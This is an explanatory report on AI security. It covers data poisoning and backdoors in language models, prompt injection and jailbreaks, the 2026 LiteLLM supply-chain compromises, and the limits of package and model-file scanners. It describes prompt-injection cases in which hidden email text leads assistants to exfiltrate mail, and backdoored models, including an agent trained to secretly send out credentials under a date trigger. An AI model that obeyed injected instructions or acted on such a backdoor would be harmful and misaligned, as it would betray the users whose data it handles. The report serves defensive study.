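# Security practices for AI systems: vetting components, trusted hardware, limits on access, attack detection and disclosure

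## The parts of an AI system and the ways they are attacked

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI models, the data and software behind them, and the machines that run them. Because an AI system is software on a server, most of its security problems are those of computing in general, such as stolen passwords and unpatched bugs. The model itself adds further problems. A training process, rather than a programmer, produces its rules by fitting them to examples, and they are stored in learned numbers called weights. This lets attackers mislead, corrupt and copy a model in ways that ordinary software does not allow, and it also makes repair harder. Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, compares fixing a weakness in a trained model to fixing a flaw in hardware, which is notoriously difficult, and contrasts both with patching software,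 which is relatively easy.

Security specialists usually sort harms into losses of confidentiality (the system leaks something), integrity (it gets something wrong) and availability (it slows down or stops). All three apply to AI. Judging a defence also requires a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

### An email assistant, part by part

A company's staff might use an assistant that runs on a language model to read and summarise incoming mail, draft replies and look things up in company files.

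Suppose the company took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on the company's old correspondence. Anyone who can slip material into either collection can attempt data poisoning, tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Crude poisoning only makes the model worse, but a more careful attacker can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, reproduce a well-known example in which a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign once a yellow square appeared on it. For the assistant, the trigger might be an odd phrase that makes it treat any sender as trusted. An attacker can also poison a model without breaking in. Lohn describes one who first releases harmless programs that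 resemble his malware, so that an antivirus product that learns from the programs it scans learns to classify the whole family as safe.

An AI system includes ordinary code around the model, much of it written by strangers. A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run. If someone puts hostile code into a dependency, that code runs with whatever rights the assistant has. This happened in October 2026, when users downloaded a credential-stealing version of LiteLLM, a popular tool among AI developers, about 49,000 times, according to figures that Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

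The weights are a file. A thief who copies it can run the model without the owner's limits or logs, and can spend as long as they like searching it for weaknesses.

Attackers can also target the servers and chips. Unless the hardware prevents it, a server's administrator can read whatever passes through its memory, including the company's mail. An intruder with the same access can interfere with the system too. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, mention slowing it, flooding its output with false positives and degrading its accuracy. They also point to research showing that when engineers round a model's weights to fewer digits to fit it onto cheaper hardware, the effects of the rounding can trigger a backdoor.

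Staff use the model through a query interface, which takes in questions and returns answers. In model extraction, an attacker collects enough answers to train an imitation of the model, again without breaking in. Lohn wrote that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to work out how a model operates, though that estimate predates today's very large language models. Answers can also reveal training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so an unusually confident answer about John Doe's medical data suggests that his file was in the training set. This attack is called membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker makes many small adjustments to the input to work backwards from a name to an approximate face.

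Most of the research has focused on attacks through inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker could change a scanned invoice in ways that no employee would notice but that make the assistant's image reader misclassify it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, hoping that the assistant will follow them instead of doing the user's task. This can work because the email and the user's request both reach the model as text. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection, but the user carries out a jailbreak and is the victim of a prompt injection.

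The outputs are the last part of the system. If the assistant can only show a summary, a successful injection produces a misleading summary, but if it can send mail or load web addresses, the same injection can send the contents of the inbox to the attacker.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

White-box access means seeing a model's internals. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. The distinction matters because white-box access lets an attacker compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel of an image, the direction of change that would most increase the model's error. The simplest method takes one small step that way:

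x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, and ε is the small amount by which each pixel may change. Lohn applied this method repeatedly to a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building. An ordinary image classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would hardly notice, it labelled the image a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The program took fewer than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. However, Lohn had an exact copy of the model. Without one, an attacker can probe the target with queries, or alter the image using a different model and hope that it also fools the target. It often does, although forcing a particular wrong answer is harder this way.

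Researchers do not use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" consistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collected definitions from published papers. The papers differ on whether a "white-box" attacker knows the training data, and at least one describes a "black-box" attacker who already has trained models for the same task. A defence described as stopping "black-box attacks" may therefore protect against few attacks.

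An adaptive attacker knows that a defence is present and designs the attack around it. If the company's mail filter looks for phrases that tell the reader to disregard earlier instructions, the attacker words the message differently. Security engineers have assumed such opponents since the nineteenth century. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is because an owner can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need years to replace a leaked design. A defence for an AI system should likewise hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that many real attackers get no feedback from the system they attack and may not know that it uses machine learning. A defence that works only against poorly informed attackers therefore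 still has value, but it isn't safe to rely on it alone.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 100 hostile emails reach an assistant and it follows the instructions in 5 of them, the rate is 5%. Even a rate this low can still matter, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each email independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

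A test in which no attack succeeds still needs careful interpretation. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret file from an AI assistant by emailing it. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked. The true success rate would very probably be below 0.05% if these had been independent, equally good attempts, but they were not. The assistant was instructed not to reply, so senders learned little from failing, and after about 500 emails it had noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. The model's developer had also specifically trained it to resist prompt injection.

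The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose the company receives 1,000 emails a day, 2 of them hostile, and a detector catches both while flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 12 alarms a day, and about 10 are false because harmless emails far outnumber hostile ones. When Google searched an archive of public web pages for common injection phrases, most of the hits were harmless, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection.

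### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

Few of the defences were invented for AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is largely about people who use AI against others, but it also urged AI developers to borrow from computer security. It recommended red teaming (having friendly experts attack a system), formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), security tools, secure hardware and responsible disclosure of flaws. Disclosure is more awkward for AI because a flaw in a model may have no patch. The paper also asked researchers to explore alternatives to full openness, such as licensing access to a model from a central point.

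Lohn was more pessimistic about defending the model itself. Defenders "appear to be losing", he wrote, because each new defence prompted an attack that broke it. A method that protected an image classifier from attacks that limited the average change per pixel might fail against attacks that limited the maximum change instead. He expected robustness to come from the system around the model. An altered stop sign does little harm to a car that also has laser sensors, detects crossing traffic and takes into account that junctions usually have stop signs. The equivalent safeguard for the email assistant is to require an employee to approve any payment, regardless of the summary.

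### What attackers do in practice

Lohn also predicted that attacks on models would become common. Two years later Apruzzese and colleagues, some of them at Meta and the security company Norton, argued that the attackers companies faced used simple tactics. Their case studies included Facebook's spam detector, which had four layers. The upper layers, which need not use machine learning, could block most attacks. A commercial detector of phishing pages failed mostly because of natural changes that its developers had not foreseen, and simple, decades-old tricks could get past it. The researchers found no sign of gradient-based attacks. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, so the number of queries alone did not reflect the time people had spent.

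They concede that the absence of evidence is weak support, since nobody can prove that no attacker computes gradients. Later work mostly relies on their finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions and adds that outsiders cannot normally query such systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. It notes that in some of them academics attacked a live product without malice, which leaves it unclear who would do so maliciously.

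The academic attacks are still possible. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that the conditions for all six of the most studied attacks occur in practice. But researchers tended to assume that attackers could alter more of the training data than an outsider could, or make more queries than a company would allow. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little information about assistants like the one in the example.

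Smith and Ingram conclude that conventional cyber attacks on an AI system are often easier than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access". That condition matters because an attacker who already controls the server doesn't need an adversarial example; he can edit the weights or read the mail directly. An outsider has to get in first, so for him the fair comparison is between breaking in and sending an email.

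Incident figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the view that breaches of AI systems come from conventional security weaknesses. The Ponemon Institute gathers the data for IBM's yearly study of data breaches only from organisations that have suffered one, so the figures don't measure how often companies in general are hit. In IBM (2025), 13% of these organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and another 8% were unsure. In IBM (2026), more than 20% of 602 organisations reported one. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with such a breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data.

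Across breaches of all kinds, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) traces 31% to software flaws and finds a third party involved in 48%. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gathers 312,868 security discussions among developers on the code and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. A close reading of 753 of them found problems in ordinary software and outside tools as well as in models and data.

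Prompt injection fits the argument least well because it requires neither gradients nor access to the system. IBM lists it among the costliest attacks on AI, at an average of $5.89 million per incident, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall. Attempts on the open web are still mostly amateurish. Google's scan found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and a few attempts at data theft that looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the archive Google scanned excludes most social media and all private email. Google expects more attacks, partly because attackers now use AI agents to automate their work. This automation weakens the older argument based on how much engineering effort an attack required. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar findings by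 the security firm Forcepoint.

Attackers also target AI assistants that read email. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the employee and hidden text for the employee's AI assistant, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. If the employee overlooked the message, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda, which sells email protection, did not say how widespread the campaign was.

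*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) discusses a flaw that shows what a successful prompt injection could do. When a user asked the Superhuman email assistant to summarize recent mail, one hostile message in the inbox caused it to send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. The message supplied the instruction, but the data left through an ordinary web setting that let the assistant load images from a Google address, where forms also accept data. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

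## Vetting software libraries

An AI application may contain very little code of its own. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of Google Translate, which Google's engineers cut from 500,000 lines of code to 500 when they switched to machine learning. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a shared library of 2.5 million lines. Hardly anyone who uses such a library has read it, so developers need another basis for trusting it.

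### From source code to running program

A library's developers write its source code, usually in a public repository on GitHub. A build pipeline, a series of automated steps on a server, turns the source into a package and uploads it to a registry. Python, the main language of machine learning, has the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript has npm. An installer on the user's machine then downloads the package and every package it depends on. Finally, the application runs the library's code.

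Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that npm runs a package's setup scripts during installation, with all the user's privileges, so installing a package can be enough to run hostile code. They also cite an estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages by other people.

The simplest attack at the registry is typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a malicious package a name very close to a popular package's and waits for someone to mistype. Lohn reports at least 40 cases on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, including one package that was downloaded more than half a million times. In 2016 an undergraduate used typosquatting to infect 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

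Typing a package's name correctly doesn't help when an attacker has taken over the real package. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer behind SSH Decorator, a library for secure connections, and changed the code to send out its users' secret keys. The volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, got tired of the work and handed it to another volunteer, who altered the library to steal Bitcoin. Lohn wanted the US government to keep a repository of the most critical machine learning resources, evaluated for security. He was also worried about poisoned datasets and pretrained models, which need different checks.

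*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials or publishing token to release 41 malicious versions of 15 existing packages. Most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). But malware in an established package reaches people who install or update the package as usual, and attackers can use the keys it steals from them to compromise other packages.

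### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to more than 100 language models. Many companies run it as a central server that stores their keys for all of these services, so whoever breaks into that server can use every account. Attackers compromised the package twice in 2026.

In March, LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically installed a tampered version of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The attackers obtained a publishing token and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, where users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The figure of 2,500 organisations is an estimate of exposure by the security company CloudSEK, which called for independent verification.

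LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository, signed its container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs) and stopped relying on long-lived publishing tokens. Park's (2026) Korean account of the second attack, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, notes that all these defences were in place at the time.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account of the second attack. The attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly put a configuration file into a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

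On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. GitHub didn't require a second login factor, because such tokens count as already authenticated. The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system that sent out the tokens of two more engineers, and deleted the records of those jobs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

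On 21 October the attacker set out to make the official pipeline build from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement. As a further safeguard, a release started by an engineer normally needs approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But the company was shipping fixes more often than usual that week and had let any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

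Wang adds that the owner's token alone could have removed the approval rule. The two engineers' tokens mainly made the release look normal in the logs. Keeping the device in the office would therefore have made the attack easier to detect but might not have prevented it, while revoking the key in May would have blocked the route the attacker took.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and in container registries seven minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, and the last container images were gone by 14:20. The security company Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads. As Park points out, that figure includes copies fetched by mirrors and build caches, so it isn't a count of infected machines.

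The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services, and installed a backdoor that let the attacker run more code. The malware started whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this fitted a known kind of fraud, in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

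### Exact versions and hashes

Installers fetch the newest version of LiteLLM unless the developer specifies one. Fixing an exact version is called "pinning", and it would have protected anyone who had already pinned an earlier release. The people at risk were those who installed LiteLLM unpinned from PyPI during those 104 minutes, and those who ran container images under the new version number or a moving label such as "latest". PyPI estimated from March download figures that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned.

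A version number alone does not fully protect against malicious files, because files can be added to an existing release. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a file even to an old, trusted release on PyPI, the Python package index. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method.

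Developers can use hashes to detect altered packages before installing them. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A developer can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the application needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match.

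But a matching hash shows only that two files are identical. StepSecurity found that in one of the March releases, the package's own list of contents included the malicious file with a valid hash. A developer who created a lock file at noon on 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM release. The installer would then have accepted that release and rejected a clean one.

Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone updates the pin. Many projects leave this to a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates for a developer to accept. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research which found that 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot settings are daily, and that other automated tools accept about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. If a project checks for updates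 daily and accepts them automatically, a pin could move to a malicious release within a day without anyone reviewing it.

The bots also create work. In the ten months that Tanaka and colleagues studied, Dependabot proposed 95,516 library updates across 1,462 popular projects, or about 65 per project.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file. A provenance record is a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built. PyPI combines these ideas in Trusted Publishing. It accepts uploads from a named build pipeline, which gets a short-lived token for each release, instead of from anyone who holds a long-lived token. Users can then notice when a release did not come through the project's usual pipeline.

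That is a good answer to the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded the malicious versions with a stolen token. In October it made no difference. LiteLLM's own pipeline fetched the attacker's code, built it, signed it and published it, so the signature was genuine. **A valid signature shows which pipeline built a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the file is safe.**

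A provenance record could have helped if it named the repository that the code came from and the user's installer refused code from any repository other than the expected one. A program comparing the two names would catch an extra hyphen that a person might well overlook. However, the pipeline fetched this code from an outside repository while it was running, so a record that named only the pipeline and its own repository would have looked normal.

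Comparing the package with the public source code would have been more useful. Singh (2026) did this on the day of the attack, in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The package contained three files and a line in its build settings that were not in LiteLLM's public repository.

But legitimate packages often differ from their source too. Singh found small edits in four other files, and LiteLLM's clean releases had the same edits. A check that rejected every mismatch would have rejected those releases, so someone has to work out which differences are harmless. The comparison would also have found nothing if the attacker had put the code into the real repository, which the owner's token allowed. Developers might have noticed it there, though.

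### Waiting before adopting a release

A company can also set its installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which developers call a cooldown. This gives other people time to find the malware and the registry time to remove it. It works well against attacks on popular packages because these tend to be discovered within hours. PyPI's other incident in March hit a package called Telnyx. The table combines PyPI's figures for both March incidents with the October times from The Hacker News.

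| Malicious release | Time to first report | Time to quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 27 min | 1 h 44 min |

A cooldown of even one day would have stopped all three. It would have worked in October without anyone judging whether the release was safe, so it is probably the effective check that takes the least effort.

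A cooldown depends on someone else examining the release early. In March the malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed the machines it infected, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. A more competent attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. Cooldowns would still be useful if everyone adopted them, because security companies scan new releases without waiting for customers to install them. But inconspicuous malware in an obscure package can go undetected for longer than any reasonable delay. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

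Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of their 1,462 projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026, ten months after it became generally available. Seven days was the most common setting, and none of the 135 abandoned the cooldown altogether. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, around the time that attackers hijacked axios, a popular JavaScript package, though the researchers don't claim that the attack caused the rise.

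The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. This matters more for projects that would otherwise update quickly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects using Maven, a registry for Java, took to adopt releases with security fixes. The median was 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had set it to propose new versions as they came out. An extra week would add little to the first figure but about two thirds to the second.

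Dependabot and a similar bot called Renovate reduce this drawback by skipping the cooldown for security updates. But Dependabot recognises a security update only once someone has published an advisory about the flaw, so a fix released before its advisory is delayed like any other update.

LiteLLM's users faced this problem in the week of the attack. The company advised them to stay on version 1.106.2 or another release from before the attack. It was also giving paying customers early access to a fix for a separate vulnerability, which it planned to make public on 27 October. Users would soon need a new release to get that fix.

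### How well scanners work

Package scanners look for signs of malice in a package's code, description or behaviour when run in isolation. Guo and colleagues tested 11 of them on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Precision, the share of flagged packages that were malicious, ranged from 50% to almost 100%. Recall, the share of malicious packages the scanner caught, ranged from 44% to 99%.

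Malicious packages are hard to detect because they use the same functions as harmless ones. A command that starts another program may be part of a normal build or may give an intruder control of the machine. IntelGuard, the scanner with the best balance of precision and recall, has a language model compare the code with reports of earlier attacks. Recall was 49 percentage points lower when the researchers had the same model judge the code alone, using their own version of another tool's method. Scanners that analyse code could not detect about a fifth of the malware, because the attack was somewhere else in the package.

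These results probably overstate how well the scanners work. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to npm not requiring a scan before publication. The scanners caught, on average, only about half of the malware that checked whether it was running in a test environment. Scanners also become outdated. One machine-learning scanner's score fell from 87% on packages from 2021 to 39% on those from 2023, as attackers moved to short, plain code that resembled ordinary packages.

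Attackers now have better ways to disguise malicious packages. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that in August 2026 Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Amazon said that generative AI was already changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems. If disguising malware becomes easy, a larger share of it will presumably be disguised, and scanners will do worse than they did in tests on older packages.

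False alarms are the other drawback. Nearly half of the packages in the npm test were malicious, but very few are on a real registry, so a larger share of the alerts there would be false. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-positive rates of 15–30% for existing PyPI scanners and more than 4,000 false alerts a week, enough to make some organisations turn their scanners off or loosen the settings.

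Newer scanners have done much better on live data. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test demos, and the rest were pranks, such as a package that filled the screen with the words "Crazy Thursday". Nobody knows how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

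The right sensitivity depends on who is using the scanner. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on two 37-day trials of the same method. For PyPI's maintainers, the researchers set the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The scanner checked 91,949 packages and produced about 2.5 real detections and 2 false alarms a day. A large software company used only 1,596 packages over the period, so the researchers could set the rate to 10% and still get only 1.24 false alarms a day.

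People have to review what scanners flag. To check the labels in their collection, Guo and colleagues had three specialists review 7,787 supposedly malicious packages. This took about 287 hours of expert time, or a little over two minutes per package, though the specialists read only the suspicious passages that scanners had already located. They rejected 1,367 of the packages, so published lists of malware contain a fair number of errors.

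Scanning didn't stop LiteLLM 1.107.0 from reaching users in October, because PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan packages after publication. A company that scanned each package before installing it might have caught this one, since it contained a scrambled program set to run whenever Python started, which is unusual for a library. But a scanner is also a dependency, and in March attackers got in through one that LiteLLM's pipeline ran.

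### Private mirrors and lists of components

A private mirror is a company's own store of packages. Staff machines install from the mirror and can't reach the public registry, so the company can apply all its checks in one place. Lohn proposed something similar for the US government. A mirror that admitted releases only after a few days or a review would have kept out version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's separate registry for paying customers never carried the malicious version.

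A mirror that copies every new release would have passed the malware on, and might have kept it after PyPI removed the original. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious versions from npm mirrors after the registry had stopped serving them. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found the same problem in the Go programming language, whose installers usually download through a shared proxy. At least 1,577 files had entered the proxy before their source disappeared from GitHub, and malicious modules often remained available on the proxy long afterwards. Mirror operators therefore have to track removals as well as new releases, which takes staff time.

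A software bill of materials lists every package in an application, including indirect dependencies. It would not have stopped the attack, but on 21 October a company with an up-to-date list could have looked up which of its systems contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. Companies without one had to search machine by machine. The list has to cover build servers and developers' laptops as well as finished products, because the malware ran wherever someone had installed the package.

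Removing the package was not enough either, so LiteLLM told anyone who had installed it on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every password and access key the computer could reach.

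## Vetting downloaded models, datasets and agent add-ons

Few companies train a language model from scratch. The company with the email assistant would more likely download one from Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2.5 million models, and adapt it. The file might contain code that attacks the computer when someone loads it, much as a malicious library does. Or it might contain no hostile code but hold a model that someone has trained to misbehave. These dangers need different checks, because a model that passes every scan for hostile code can still have a backdoor.

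### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. PyTorch, a major machine learning library, adopted it for models in 2018, and most of the industry followed, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

A model is mostly numbers, but Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object, including objects that need code to rebuild them. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions that Python carries out when someone loads the file. These instructions can call any Python function, so an attacker can add a call that steals passwords, and the model may still load and work normally.

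The safetensors format has no such interpreter. A safetensors file contains a short header, which lists the name and size of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory and has no instructions to run. But Liu and colleagues found that most models still used pickle, because replacing it would take coordinated work across many projects.

Repositories therefore scan pickle files. Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions the file calls against a list. A list of banned functions is easy to get around, because many innocent-looking functions in common libraries call a banned one internally. Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use, and the best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them. A list of permitted functions is stricter, but it produces many false alarms because different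 libraries legitimately need different functions. Hugging Face's scanner combines both lists and leaves users to judge any function on neither list, which few are qualified to do.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five freely available tools on 3,000 popular models from Hugging Face and 3,000 malicious models that they had built to evade detection.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
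|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for banned functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for banned functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Looks for functions not on a permitted list | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses to load functions not on a permitted list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so a flag is almost no evidence that a model is malicious. ModelTracer did best, but it has to run the suspect file, which takes more computing power and should be done on an isolated machine. Malware that recognises a test environment can also escape detection by staying inactive.

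The restricted loader is probably the most useful of the five, because PyTorch turns it on by default and it blocks the file instead of just reporting it. It stopped every model that used either of two attack methods but only 39 of the 1,000 that used a third, which works only if the victim also installs an extra package. Only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face came with a standard list of packages to install, so users have some reason to be suspicious of a model that does. One drawback is that the loader refused 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face in an earlier test, and some popular publishers tell their users to switch it off.

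Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. Four of its five scanners missed all three attack methods, and the fifth marked two as suspicious.

These tests show how well scanners perform against skilled attackers, but most uploads don't come from skilled attackers. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, and another that found 14 among 12,793. A clean scan result is usually right, but mainly because nearly all models are harmless.

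### Flaws in the software that loads models

A company that accepts only safetensors files can still be attacked through the program that loads them. A model usually comes with settings as well as weights, and the loading library uses the settings to select which software components to assemble. If the library lets the settings specify any function, an attacker can make it run a harmful one, whatever format the weights are in. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in model-loading code from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple.

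Pickle can also turn up where users don't expect it. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five common libraries, including NVIDIA's NeMo, open a pickle file, often after unpacking an archive or decompressing data. Existing scanners missed 19 of these routes completely. Sensible precautions are to keep the loading library up to date and to open an unfamiliar model first on a machine with no stored passwords or internet connection.

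### Why a file scan can't find a backdoor

A backdoor in a model is stored in ordinary weights rather than in code, so a file scanner that looks for function calls won't find it. Using safetensors doesn't remove the backdoor, because the format stores backdoored weights the same way as clean ones. A signature doesn't help either, since it shows who released a file and not how the model behaves.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing very little of a model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters in under six minutes, which made the model produce a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next word matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are very few, and printing a marker word does no harm, but the experiment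 suggests that a backdoor can leave a model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes an open model trained to work as an agent that sends out stored credentials, but only when the system date is in 2026. The user sees the same reply whether or not the agent sends them. A company that tested this agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

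An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to the model, because developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

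The backdoor worked almost equally well at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the models with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the text would have had to supply about 600 times as much.

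The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack succeeded when the researchers poisoned the later, smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. This backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

The figure of 250 may not be enough for every backdoor. The researchers tested simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish and switching from English to German, but nothing as complicated as an agent that steals data under certain conditions. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not check whether one planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds. Today's leading models also have many more than 13 billion weights.

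The result still matters for anyone who vets datasets, because it means spot checks won't work. If the documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about one in a million would be poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

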